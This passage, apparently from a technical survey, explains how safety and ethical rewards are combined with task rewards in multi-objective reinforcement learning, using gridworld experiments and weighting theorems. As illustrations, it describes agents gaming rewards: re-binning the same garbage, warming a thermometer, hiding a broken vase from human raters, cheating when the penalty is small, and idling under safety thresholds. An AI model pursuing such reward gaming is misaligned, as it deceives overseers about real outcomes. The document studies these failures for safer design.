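The ethical reward for a step is the sum of the two.

Their example is the Public Civility Game, in which two agents travel to their destinations and one finds garbage blocking its path. The moral value is civility, and the norm is not to hit the other agent with the garbage.

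| What the agent does with the garbage | Normative | Evaluative | Ethical reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws it at the other agent | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Throws it aside, hitting no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it to the bin | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The task reward is −1 per step and +20 at the destination, so the detour to the bin lowers the total task reward. Under an ethical-optimal policy, the agent takes the garbage to the bin and then reaches the destination as fast as possible. Whether the agent learns this policy depends on the weight given to the ethical reward.

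Throwing the garbage aside is not very civil, but it earns 0 because no norm forbids it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose this scoring to avoid restricting the agent further. It also saves work, since the designer has to rate only praiseworthy acts.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest ethical return breaks no norms and earns as much evaluative reward as possible. The proof assumes that some policy can do both. Suppose that assumption fails because a robot can reach two pieces of litter only by shoving someone aside, which a norm forbids. Shoving loses 1 point and binning both pieces earns 2, so the robot gets the highest ethical reward by shoving. They also assume that the norms never contradict each other, which excludes genuine moral dilemmas.

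The game makes rule-breaking easy to detect because hitting the other agent is one of the actions the agent can choose. On a real street, a camera or classifier would have to recognise it. Suppose that 5 of an agent's 1,000 actions break a rule, and that the detector catches 90% of violations but also flags 2% of harmless actions. It will report four or five real violations and about 20 false ones, so the agent learns mostly to avoid whatever sets off false alarms. Vamplew and colleagues cite two 2023 studies suggesting that current ways of specifying rewards may often lead to errors.

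Rewards for good acts can fail even when the detector works perfectly. If an agent received +1 every time it put garbage in a bin, it could keep taking the same garbage out and putting it back. Rewarding the net change in street cleanliness would avoid that particular loop. A related mistake is to reward an intermediate step too heavily. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a small example in which the agent must pass through an intermediate state to reach its goal. If the reward for that state is large enough, a policy that maximises the reward can be badly misaligned with the real goal.

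Finally, a rule covers only the harms that someone thought of. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) criticise systems built on restrictions in *AI apology* because nobody can define every undesirable outcome. They built an agent with two safety components that apologises and changes its behaviour when a simulated user reacts badly. But the method needs a separate objective for each reason a user might be upset, so the agent can't correct a harm that its designer didn't include.

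### Quantities with a set point

Some quantities should be neither too high nor too low. If a designer simply rewards warmth, the agent has a reason to keep heating a room that is already too hot. A better component penalises the distance from a target, or set point, *x*\*:

reward = −|*x* − *x*\*|

With a target of 21°C, both 18°C and 24°C earn −3. The designer can square the distance to make large errors count for more. Without squaring, three hours at 1°C from the target earn −3 in total, the same as one hour at 3°C from it. Squaring leaves the first total at −3 but lowers the second to −9.

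The designer needs to know the target and whether errors above and below it are equally bad, which they often aren't. For a person with diabetes, blood glucose levels of 2 and 10 mmol/L are equally far from a target of 6, but the low level can cause unconsciousness and the high one is much less urgent. A steeper penalty below the target would reflect this difference.

A net-change reward doesn't suit set points, because an agent could let a room freeze all day and still score perfectly if it returned the room to 21°C by evening. The agent should instead lose points for every step the room spends away from the target temperature. Averaging the temperature before measuring its distance from the target would also be a mistake, since a room that alternates between 11°C and 31°C averages 21°C. Even a well-written penalty depends on the sensor, so an agent that can warm the thermometer directly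 may avoid the penalty without warming the room.

### Learning a component from people

People often recognise bad conduct more easily than they can define it, so a designer can train a model to produce the safety reward. One approach uses demonstrations. The algorithm observes what people do and looks for a reward that would make their behaviour close to the best available. Another uses comparisons, in which people see two examples of behaviour and choose the better one, and the model learns scores that predict their choices. A common formula is

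probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

where *r* is the model's score. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time.

Learning a reward model from human judgements means the designer doesn't have to write the rules, but it requires suitable data and people with good judgement. People can also judge only what they see. If a robot hides a broken vase and they prefer the tidy-looking room, the model learns to reward hiding the damage.

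Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give an early example of an ethical reward component learned from ordinary behaviour. They assume that most people act ethically most of the time, whatever their goal, so data about people walking or shopping can serve for many tasks. Their agent receives a penalty when it favours an action that people almost never take in the same situation. It receives a bonus for taking an action that people nearly always take, if its own policy makes that action less likely than the human policy does. Both the penalty and the bonus grow with the gap between the two policies.

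The test used a game called *Grab a Milk*, in which a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid to fetch milk. The grid contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a crying baby's square comforts the baby, but moving onto any other baby's square hurts it. The task reward is 20 points for the milk and −1 for every other step, regardless of what happens to the babies. Adding the learned component made the robot hurt fewer babies and comfort more. It comforted more than the people in the data did, because it could plan a route past several crying babies.

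However, Wu and Lin simulated those people, using random walks that followed rules Wu and Lin had set about babies 95% of the time. The experiment shows that the method can recover rules hidden in behaviour, but it doesn't test the assumption that real behaviour is mostly ethical. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues question this assumption, arguing that observation can align an agent with people's habits without making it ethical, and can't guarantee that it will follow norms it must never break, such as a rule against stealing. Wu and Lin's method also classes rare actions as potentially unethical, even though an action may be rare because it is unusually kind or because few people have ever faced the situation.

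### The objection from virtue ethics

Ghasemi and Crowley criticise both rules and rewards in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025). They argue that rules written in advance work badly when a situation is ambiguous or norms change, and that an agent can obey them without forming lasting habits. They also argue that rewards, especially single ones, can hide trade-offs and encourage agents to exploit the measure. They want designers to aim for virtues such as honesty and fairness, which they describe as dispositions that persist when incentives, partners or circumstances change.

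This would change how designers test an agent. In the Public Civility Game, for instance, they could replace the second agent or increase the reward for speed, then check whether the first agent still uses the bin.

Ghasemi and Crowley propose that agents learn habits by watching imperfect but well-meaning examples, and that each virtue have its own reward component. They also recommend affinity-based reinforcement learning, an existing method that keeps a policy close to a model of virtuous behaviour called a virtue prior. The agent maximises

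average return − λ × *L*

where *L* is the mean squared difference between its action probabilities and those of the prior. In an earlier experiment in a simulated role-playing world, a larger λ made the agent choose the virtuous action more often. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that this world was very simple, that the results depended on the choice of λ and prior, and that a good prior may be hard to construct for complex problems.

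A small calculation suggests that this method alone doesn't produce a stable disposition, because a large enough reward for lying overcomes the penalty. Suppose an agent makes one choice between honesty and lying, the prior chooses honesty 90% of the time, and lying earns *g* more points. The agent chooses its probability of honesty, *p*, to maximise *g*(1 − *p*) − λ(*p* − 0.9)², where the second term is the penalty. The best *p* is 0.9 − *g*/(2λ), or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 10, the agent is honest 80% of the time if lying earns 2 more points and 40% of the time if it earns 10 more. At 18 points or more, it always lies.

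Ghasemi and Crowley's most ambitious proposal combines several approaches. A filter first blocks actions that violate non-negotiable constraints. A router then chooses between a virtue-based policy and one that aims for the best outcomes, having learned from social interaction when each is appropriate. They present this as a conceptual framework and report no experiments with it. Someone would still have to write the filter's constraints and decide which values the router should learn. They leave open whether such an agent can avoid turning all its ethical guidance back into a single reward.

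## Weighting the components and adding them up

The simplest rule for combining reward components is the weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*V*ₙ

Here *V*ᵢ is a policy's value on component *i*, and *w*ᵢ is a positive number that the designer picks. Doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the ranking of policies alone, so only the ratios between weights matter. With one task reward and one safety component, the designer can fix the task weight at 1 and choose a single number *w*:

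score = task return + *w* × safety return

The designer can apply the weights at each step instead of to the totals, so any standard single-reward algorithm will work. This explains much of the method's popularity.

Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose a typical weighted-sum reward for software that supports people with depression or addiction. The reward adds a score for keeping the user engaged to a score for suiting the user's emotional state, then subtracts a penalty whenever an action violates a safety rule. Each of the three terms has its own weight. The paper doesn't set values for these weights and leaves testing to future work.

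Choosing the weights is hard because each one both converts between unrelated units, such as minutes of engagement and numbers of violations, and reflects how much the designer cares about a component. A safety weight of 5 could therefore mean great concern or almost none, depending on the units.

### How a working weight stops working

In Doors, the direct route with the doors left open returns (44, −1), and the route that closes both doors returns (42, 0). With equal weights the scores are 43 and 42, so the agent leaves the doors open. Closing them scores higher only if 42 > 44 − *w*, so *w* must exceed 2.

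That threshold is the price of closing the doors, two extra moves at one point each. Above it, the exact weight makes no difference to the best route, which is the same at 2.1 as at 2,000. In general, a safer policy A beats a riskier policy B when

*w* > (task return of B − task return of A) / (safety return of A − safety return of B)

Suppose the designer chooses a weight of 3 for the safety component. The scores are 41 with the doors open and 42 with them closed, so the agent closes them. A colleague then multiplies the task reward by 10, perhaps to make training run more smoothly. The two routes now return (440, −1) and (420, 0), which gives scores of 437 and 420, so the agent leaves the doors open. The safety component and its weight haven't changed, and the task reward still ranks every route as it did before, but the weight now has to exceed 20 for the agent to close the doors.

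If the penalty for each step is 3 points instead of 1, closing the doors lowers the return by 6 points, so the weight must exceed 6. If instead the reward for reaching the goal rises from 50 to 500, every route gains 450 points and the weight still only has to exceed 2. The size of the returns is therefore a poor guide to the weight, because only the differences in return between policies matter.

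*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021) credits Vamplew and colleagues' 2018 paper with pointing out this sensitivity to scale. The sensitivity matters most when the agent must meet the ethical objective in full. For example, a robot sent to buy an object should never steal it, however the designer scales the reward for speed.

### Ethical embedding

*Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar) shows how to choose a weight that is certain to be large enough in cases like the shopping robot. The method, called ethical embedding, combines a task reward and an ethical reward into one reward that an agent can maximise only by behaving ethically.

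They call a policy ethical if it breaks the norms as little as possible and also earns as much reward for praiseworthy acts as possible. An ethical-optimal policy is one that earns the highest task return among the ethical policies. The goal is to find the smallest *w* for which every policy that maximises

task return + *w* × ethical return

is ethical-optimal. They want the smallest because it interferes least with the agent's learning.

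The method's one condition is that at least one ethical policy exists. Philosophers call this idea "ought implies can". The condition fails for the robot that had to shove someone aside to reach the litter.

If the condition holds, a large enough weight always exists. Any unethical policy has a lower ethical return than the ethical-optimal one. Its task return may be higher, but that advantage is fixed, while the penalty for its lower ethical return grows with *w*, so above some weight its total score is lower. A finite problem has a finite number of policies that make no random choices, so any weight above the largest of these thresholds rules out all the unethical ones. Random mixtures don't change this, because the score of a mixture is an average of the scores of its policies. The remaining policies all have the same ethical return, so the one with the highest task return scores highest,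 and it is ethical-optimal.

The weight on the ethical value may have to be very large. Suppose an ethical policy has a task value of 8 and an ethical value of 10, while a policy that cheats has a task value of 15 and an ethical value of 0. The ethical policy scores higher when 8 + 10*w* > 15, so the weight *w* must exceed 0.7. If the cheating policy instead breaks a rule so rarely that its ethical value is 9.9, the condition becomes 8 + 10*w* > 15 + 9.9*w*, and *w* must exceed 70. Rare cheating does much less harm, but preventing it requires a weight a hundred times as large because it gains far more task value per unit of harm.

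The same argument doesn't work for every compromise, because some, like the care robot's occasional reminder, lie inside the convex hull. The ethical-optimal policy always lies at a corner of the hull, because no policy has a higher ethical value and none with the same ethical value does better on the task.

### Computing the smallest weight

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the policies that are best for some positive *w*. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues adapt an existing method called Convex Hull Value Iteration, which works like ordinary planning but keeps a set of value vectors for each state and action instead of a single number.
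2. Sort these policies by ethical value and take the top two. The first is ethical-optimal.
3. Find the weight at which the first overtakes the second.

Comparing two policies is enough because, as *w* rises, the next most ethical policy on the hull replaces the current best one. The second most ethical policy is the last to be replaced.

They tested the algorithm on a version of the Public Civility Game in which one agent learns and the other follows a fixed routine. The learning agent gains 10 ethical points for putting the garbage in a bin and loses 10 for throwing it at the other agent. Three policies were each best for some weight.

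| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Best when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage away without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Never hits the other agent, but doesn't always use the bin | 1.43 | 1.2 | between 0.52 and 0.7 |
| Always uses the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The last two rows show that *w* must be above 0.7 for the ethical policy's total, 0.59 + 2.4*w*, to exceed 1.43 + 1.2*w*. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 0.71 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values by trial and error. Within 1,500 episodes, the agent's values settled at 0.59 and 2.4, the same as the ethical policy's.

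The 2022 journal version shows the same scaling effect as Doors. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used ethical rewards of +1 and −1 in the same game, a tenth of the earlier size, so the required weight rose from 0.7 to 7. In one place the paper gives the combined reward with a weight of 0.71 instead of 7.1, apparently a slip from the earlier scale. A weight of 0.71 would give the first policy in the table a score of about 4.3 and the ethical policy about 0.8, so the agent would go back to throwing garbage without regard for the other agent.

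Discounting also affects how large the weight must be. The experiment used a discount factor of 0.7, so 10 points for using the bin on the fifth step count as only 10 × 0.7⁴ = 2.4. The task values in the table fit a four-step trip for the first policy and a six-step trip for the last. Without discounting, those trips would be worth (17, −5) and (15, 10), and the ethical one would score higher at any weight above about 0.13. With discounting, the weight must exceed 0.55. A designer who changes the discount factor may therefore need a new weight, even if both reward functions stay the same.

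### Several values in order of priority

Most people hold more than one moral value and care about some more than others. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to any number of values in a strict order of priority. It treats the agent's own task as one more value, called achievement, and requires at least one other value to rank above it. The ethical policy is the one that comes first when policies are ranked lexicographically by these values.

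They prove that suitable weights exist by starting with the two lowest-ranked values. They use the earlier argument to show that some weight is large enough to protect the more important of the two. They then treat the weighted sum of both values as a single objective and give the next value up a weight large enough to protect it against that sum. They repeat this step until they reach the top of the ranking.

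To find actual weights, they use linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a weighted total subject to linear inequalities. If **V**\* is the list of values for the ethical policy and **w** · **V** means the weighted sum of a list **V**, the program is:

- minimise **w** · **V**\*
- while keeping **w** · **V**\* ≥ **w** · **V** + ε for every other policy on the hull
- with every weight above 0 and the achievement weight equal to 1

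The small positive number ε ensures that the ethical policy scores strictly higher than the alternatives. The program minimises the ethical policy's total score because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that the designer must give something up for each point of reward.

The example is a self-driving car in a small grid. The car can move up to two squares at a time. It earns 14 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 point for each step that doesn't get it there. It also loses 10 comfort points when it drives over a bumpy area and 10 safety points when it hits a pedestrian. Two pedestrians walk around the block and choose at random which crossing to use. The ranking puts safety first, comfort second and achievement last.

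Fourteen policies were each best for some set of weights. A car optimized only for achievement scored 10 on it, but lost 20 points on either safety or comfort and 7.5 on the other. The ethical policy scored 6 on achievement and lost no points on safety or comfort. The program returned weights of 1 for achievement and 0.75 and 0.55 for the other two values, and a Q-learning agent trained with these weights learned the ethical policy.

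Achievement has the largest weight even though it is the least important value, so the weights don't show the order of priority. This is possible because the penalties for hitting people and bumps are already large compared with the 4 points of achievement at stake. The weights also aren't necessarily the smallest that work. The ethical policy scores zero on safety and comfort, so its total is 6 whatever weights those values have, and the program doesn't favor small ones.

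The proof doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem about lexicographic orders, because the weights only have to put the right policy first, not rank every policy. An example from the 2023 paper illustrates the difference. An agent chooses once between four actions, and the third component matters most, then the first, then the second.

| Action | Rewards | Score with weights (10, 1, 100) |
|---|---|---|
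| *a*₃ | (4, 3, 8) | 843 |
| *a*₂ | (1, −2, 8) | 808 |
| *a*₄ | (5, 3, 2) | 253 |
| *a*₁ | (5, 4, −1) | −46 |

The weights put all four actions in the correct order, but they can misrank an agent that makes occasional mistakes. An agent that usually picks *a*₃ but picks *a*₁ by mistake 1% of the time averages 7.91 on the most important component, so the lexicographic order ranks it below an agent that always picks *a*₂ and gets 8. The weighted sum gives it 834 and ranks it higher. Larger weights would limit this disagreement to lower error rates but would not remove it entirely.

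The main practical limit is the cost of computing the hull. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured it in WalkRoom, an artificial grid with one dimension for each objective. These are the average times for a grid seven squares wide in each direction, on a 12-core computer:

| Objectives | States | Time to compute the hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
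| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each extra objective multiplies the number of states by seven in this test, so a larger world accounts for part of the increase. But the time grew faster than that. Adding the fifth objective multiplied it by 8, the sixth by 14 and the seventh by 25. Almost all the settings with more than seven objectives took over ten hours. The other two steps of the algorithm took a fraction of a second.

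The hull contains the best policy for every order of priority, so the designer can compute it once and repeat only the last two steps when the ranking changes. The fuller account, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence*, February 2026), reports that the car's ethical behaviour changes with the order of the values.

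Someone still has to rank the objectives. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, consider organisations such as fire departments, whose codes of ethics may list several conflicting values. They say it is difficult to find the right way to combine such values. They assume only that nobody prefers a dominated option, then compute the Pareto front and let the organisation choose from it.

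### Weights for formal norms

The same result applies when the ethical component comes from a formal system of rules. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a logic that can handle exceptions and definitions. For example, the rules can ban proceeding at a red light, permit turning right if it is safe, and define "safe". At each step, an automatic theorem prover checks whether the agent's action violates the rules, and the agent receives a fixed penalty if it does.

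Neufeld shows that if an ethical policy exists, there is a weight for which every policy that maximizes the weighted sum is ethical-optimal. This follows from the Barcelona group's theorem. Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies count as ethical, because changing it multiplies every policy's total penalty by the same number. The size still matters to a designer using a weighted sum, because the score depends on the weight times the penalty. If the penalty is cut to a tenth, the weight must be ten times as large to have the same effect.

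The experiment used a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost on a 5-by-3 grid. Pac-Man earns 200 points for eating the ghost when a power pellet has made it vulnerable, but the rules require Pac-Man to be benevolent and define eating the ghost as not benevolent. Neufeld trained each agent for 9,000 games and tested it on 1,000. In some tests, a supervisor program also blocked any action that broke the rules.

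| Agent | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Weighted sum | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The weighted sum reduced violations to a sixth, but the agent still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. The last row suggests that this wasn't unavoidable. With the supervisor, the same agent ate almost no ghosts and also scored slightly higher, so a policy that was better on both counts existed and training hadn't found it. (Neufeld traced the remaining violations to accidents in which Pac-Man ran into the ghost just as it ate the pellet.)

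The supervisor worked badly on its own. An agent trained only on the task reward kept trying forbidden actions and won fewer than half its games. Neufeld compares the agent to a car that learns a road is private only when it gets there and has to turn back. A car that had learned from penalties could have planned a legal route from the start.

### What the guarantees assume

All these theorems take the ethical reward as given. If it omits a harm, the ethical-optimal policy may cause that harm, and no weight will prevent it. Formal rules can also leave gaps. Suppose a car must brake for a pedestrian and, if it doesn't brake, must at least sound its horn. Neufeld explains that the system handles such fallback duties badly because it penalizes every action other than the required one equally. A car that didn't brake would therefore have no reason to sound its horn.

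A large weight also magnifies errors in the ethical reward. In the example where *w* had to exceed 70, a false alarm that deducts 0.1 ethical points has the same effect as losing 7 points of score, which is as much as the agent could gain by cheating.

Another assumption is that the designer can compute the values. The algorithm requires the probability of each outcome of each action, which designers rarely know outside simulations. It also finds the ethical-optimal policy in its second step, before any agent starts learning, so a designer who controls the agent could install that policy directly. The weights are more useful to a designer who controls the rewards but not the agent, which is the position Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe.

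A designer who doesn't know those probabilities can sometimes use a rough upper bound on the weight needed. In Doors, no route can earn more than 50 on the task, and the side corridor is a safe route that earns 40. Leaving a door open always loses one safety point. Any weight above 10 therefore ranks the side corridor above every route that leaves a door open, and the best safe route scores at least as high as the side corridor. Ten is five times the smallest weight that works, but the designer can find it without knowing the other routes. This shortcut requires a known minimum size for a violation, which many real problems lack. Methods for constrained problems can instead raise the weight during training until the agent meets a safety limit.

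The theorems also require the problem to be finite. For example, a car that can exceed the speed limit by any amount *v* might gain *v* points of task reward and incur an ethical penalty of *v*². If the penalty has weight *w*, the car's score is *v* − *wv*², which is highest at *v* = 1/(2*w*). Raising the weight makes the car speed less, but no weight stops it from speeding. With a penalty of *v* instead of *v*², any weight above 1 would keep the car within the limit.

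Finally, the guarantee covers only agents that find the best policy. Q-learning will find it in a small world if it trains for long enough, but it doesn't guarantee how the agent behaves during training, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues note that the agent can still act unethically and take the penalty. Using the smallest sufficient weight makes the problem worse. At a weight of 0.71 in the Public Civility Game, the ethical policy scores 2.294 and the runner-up 2.282, so a small error in the agent's estimates could reverse their order. At a weight of 2, the scores would be 5.39 and 3.83.

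## Putting safety first with priorities, thresholds and constraints

A designer who wants safety to come first can build that priority into the agent's decision rule instead of searching for a large enough weight on safety. The agent can rank the objectives, treat safety as satisfied once it reaches a threshold, or keep average harm below a limit. These rules often lead to the same behavior, but they differ when safety is uncertain, can't be fully achieved, or requires giving up a lot of task reward.

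### Strict lexicographic order

A lexicographic order works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. With safety first, this works well in Doors. The eight-move route and the side corridor tie at 0 on safety, so the task reward decides between them and the agent takes the shorter one. But they tie only because the safety component has just two possible totals. Suppose a hospital robot can take three routes, with these invented figures:

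| Route | Collisions per 1,000 trips | Minutes per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Service tunnel | 1.0 | 30 |
| Back corridor | 1.1 | 12 |
| Main hall | 8.0 | 10 |

Under a strict priority order, the robot always takes the tunnel. It spends 18 extra minutes on every trip to prevent one collision in 10,000 trips, and no task reward, however large, would change that. When safety is a probability or a physical quantity, two options rarely tie exactly on safety, so task reward almost never affects the choice.

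Ties are even rarer when safety values are learned. Two harmless actions might have estimated safety values of −0.0001 and 0.0002, and a strict priority order would choose between them based only on estimation error.

Ranking safety strictly above reward is easier to defend when the safety component counts broken rules, because many policies then tie at zero violations. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) favours this ordering for agents that follow explicit norms. Such an agent breaks as few norms as possible, then maximises reward among the remaining options.

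### Adding a threshold

Thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) gives the task more influence. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* sets out the selection rule, which the agent applies in every state:

1. Start with all the available actions.
2. Take the most important objective and keep every action whose value reaches its threshold.
3. If no action reaches the threshold, keep only the action with the highest value, or several if they tie.
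4. Move to the next objective and repeat with the actions that are left.

The task usually comes last and has no threshold, so the agent picks the remaining action with the highest task value.

If the limit is 2 collisions per 1,000 trips, the tunnel and the back corridor both meet it, and the hospital robot takes the corridor. If the limit is 10, every route meets it, and the robot takes the main hall. If the limit is 0.5, no route meets it, so the robot takes the safest one, the tunnel.

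In Doors, a threshold of −0.5 on the safety total produces the behaviour the designers want. At the start, the agent can open the first door, which leads at best to (42, 0), or take the side corridor, which leads to (40, 0). Both options meet the safety threshold, and the door offers the higher task reward. The decision is harder when the agent has shut the first door behind it and has just stepped through the second.

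| Action | Safety so far | Safety still to come | Safety total | Task total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the goal | −1 | 0 | −1 | 43 |
| Turn and close the door | −1 | +1 | 0 | 42 |

Only closing the door passes the threshold, so the agent closes it and gives up one task point. The comparison must include the reward so far, because Q-values cover only future reward. If the agent compared the Q-values alone, 0 and +1, with the threshold, both actions would pass and it would leave the door open.

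In Doors, the agent can work out its total safety reward so far from its surroundings, because the reward comes from a potential and the total depends only on whether a door is open now. In other problems, the designer has to add a running total of past rewards to the state. Researchers call the result an augmented state.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent that relies on a running total of its rewards still needs rewards after it has finished learning, unlike an ordinary agent. Earlier work had missed this practical consequence. Engineers may train a robot in a laboratory where motion-capture sensors and thermal cameras measure its reward. Without that equipment after deployment, the robot can't update its total, so it can't follow the policy it learned.

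Vamplew and Foale suggest training a second model to predict the rewards, and using its predictions both while the agent trains and afterwards. In their example, the first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, the second step lets the agent collect 4 points on either objective, and the agent's score is the lower of the two totals. An agent that sees the first reward can always finish with (4, 4). If the model instead predicts the average, (2, 2), the agent can't tell which objective is still at 0, so it has to guess and scores 2 on average. If another route always gives (3, 3), the agent should take it, but it will learn to do so only if it trains with the predictions.

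Thresholds also make learning harder to analyse. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. This works only if the best next action doesn't depend on what the agent has already earned. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) notes that the equation doesn't apply to lexicographic problems, so the few earlier methods for solving them were heuristics without guarantees. Agents that used these methods sometimes failed to reach their goal.

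### The low-impact experiments

*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* tested several selection rules based on lexicographic order against ordinary Q-learning with a single reward. The tests used Doors and three other gridworlds that Smith and colleagues describe in their later study. In all four, the agent loses one task point per step and never sees the hidden score.

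In two of the worlds, the agent carries bottles along a row of five squares, from a source at one end to a destination at the other. It earns 25 task points for each bottle it delivers, and the episode ends when it has delivered two. It can carry two at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one on a square along the way. The safety component is −1 while a bottle is on the ground and 0 otherwise, again given as a net change. The hidden score is the task return minus 50 for each bottle on the ground at the end. The agent can pick up a dropped bottle in *UnbreakableBottles* but not in *BreakableBottles*, where the bottle shatters.

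If each of the three middle squares carries that 10% risk, an agent with two bottles drops one on 27% of trips. In *BreakableBottles*, an agent that drops a bottle loses 50 hidden points and takes up to nine extra steps, so carrying both bottles means losing about 14 to 16 points on average. Carrying them one at a time takes only eight extra steps. The task reward alone favours carrying both because it doesn't include the 50-point penalty.

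In *Sokoban*, named after a puzzle game about pushing boxes, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or to the left, which takes more steps but is reversible. Reaching the goal earns 50 points. The safety component is −1 whenever the box is away from its original position, and the hidden score subtracts 25 for each wall the box touches at the end.

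TLO-A, a rule from the 2021 experiments, puts a threshold on safety but not on the task. When Smith and colleagues reran it in all four worlds, it reached the best possible behaviour by the end of training. They also multiplied one reward component at a time by various factors and recorded the average hidden score over 5,000 training episodes, including early mistakes. The table compares TLO-A with an equally weighted sum.

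| Change to the rewards | Doors, TLO-A | Doors, weighted sum | Sokoban, TLO-A | Sokoban, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | −0.47 | 10.76 | −14.97 |
| Task × 100 | 3.85 | −0.58 | 10.82 | −14.97 |
| Task ÷ 100 | 4.09 | 4.05 | 10.77 | 10.82 |
| Safety ÷ 10 | −0.63 | −0.52 | −14.95 | −14.99 |
| Safety × 100 | 2.82 | 3.95 | 10.49 | 10.86 |

Changing the scale of the task reward makes almost no difference to TLO-A, because the rule compares task values only with each other. This removes one of the main weaknesses of a weighted sum, since the designer no longer has to scale the safety reward to match the task reward. But the designer still has to set a threshold that suits the scale of the safety reward. Dividing that reward by ten ruins TLO-A's results, because the penalty for an open door falls from 1 point to 0.1, which apparently passes the threshold.

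Smith and colleagues also report that in the 2021 experiments, agents sometimes stopped doing anything useful during training when they reached situations where the risk of crossing the safety threshold was too high. The rule encourages this because task reward counts only among actions that pass on safety. When every useful action carries some risk, an agent may estimate that only waiting meets the threshold. It will then wait, even though it loses a task point at every step.

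### How errors upset a threshold

The other problem was noise in the agent's value estimates, which fluctuate while it learns. Under TLO, a small fluctuation around the threshold can reverse a decision.

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of overestimated values, a common error when Q-learning uses neural networks. In their test, a submarine trades treasure against time. Ten policies are on the Pareto front, but a weighted sum can select only four of them because the front is concave in places. The agent knew the true values of all ten policies, but the researchers added the same error to every value before each choice. They repeated this 1,000 times for each rule, with randomly chosen weights or thresholds.

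When every policy's score had the same error, the weighted sum never made a mistake, because adding the same amount to every policy leaves their order unchanged. TLO made many mistakes even when the error was tiny, and almost all its choices were wrong when the error was large. In one case, the threshold required a time score of at least −13. A policy with 18.5 points of treasure and a time score of −14 should have failed, but an error of 2.5 raised its time score to −11.5 and moved it from eighth place to first. When the errors differed between policies, the weighted sum also made mistakes, but far fewer than TLO.

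*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) studied TLO with tables of values, where the noise came only from chance events in the environment. It predicts worse problems with neural networks, which add their own errors.

Vamplew and colleagues also describe a subtler problem, which they call value function interference. It affects any non-linear rule, including TLO, and it can occur without random events in the environment. In their example, the utility is twice the first component minus the product of the other two. One action leads to a choice between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), which both have a utility of 9. Another action leads to (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. The agent should take the first action. But if it breaks the tie at random, it learns the average of the two outcomes, (7, −3, −3). That average has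 a utility of only 5, so the agent takes the second action.

A weighted sum avoids this, because the average of two options with equal scores has the same score. For other rules, breaking ties the same way every time partly solves the problem. In the experiments, this prevented the wrong final choice in almost 30% of all trials. Some failures remained, apparently because the action the agent rated best still changed during learning.

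### Treating near-ties as ties

A designer can also soften a strict priority order by ignoring small differences in safety. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent a tolerance τ. In each state, the agent keeps every action whose safety value is within τ of the best available, then chooses among them by task value. With a tolerance of 0.5 collisions per 1,000 trips, the hospital robot treats the tunnel and the back corridor as equally safe and takes the corridor.

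A threshold is a fixed level, while a tolerance is relative to the best the agent can do. Suppose building work made every route ten times as dangerous. With a threshold of 2, the robot would take the tunnel because no route would meet the threshold. With a tolerance of 0.5, it would also take the tunnel, but because the gap between the tunnel and the corridor would have grown from 0.1 to 1. If the danger instead rose by 5 collisions on every route, the gap would stay at 0.1, so the robot would still take the corridor under the tolerance, but it would take the tunnel under the threshold.

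Skalse and colleagues adapt Q-learning to this rule. The agent learns a Q-value for each objective, and when it estimates the best future value of a lower objective, it considers only actions that survive the comparison on the higher ones. They prove that the agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if:

- the states and actions are finite and the rewards bounded
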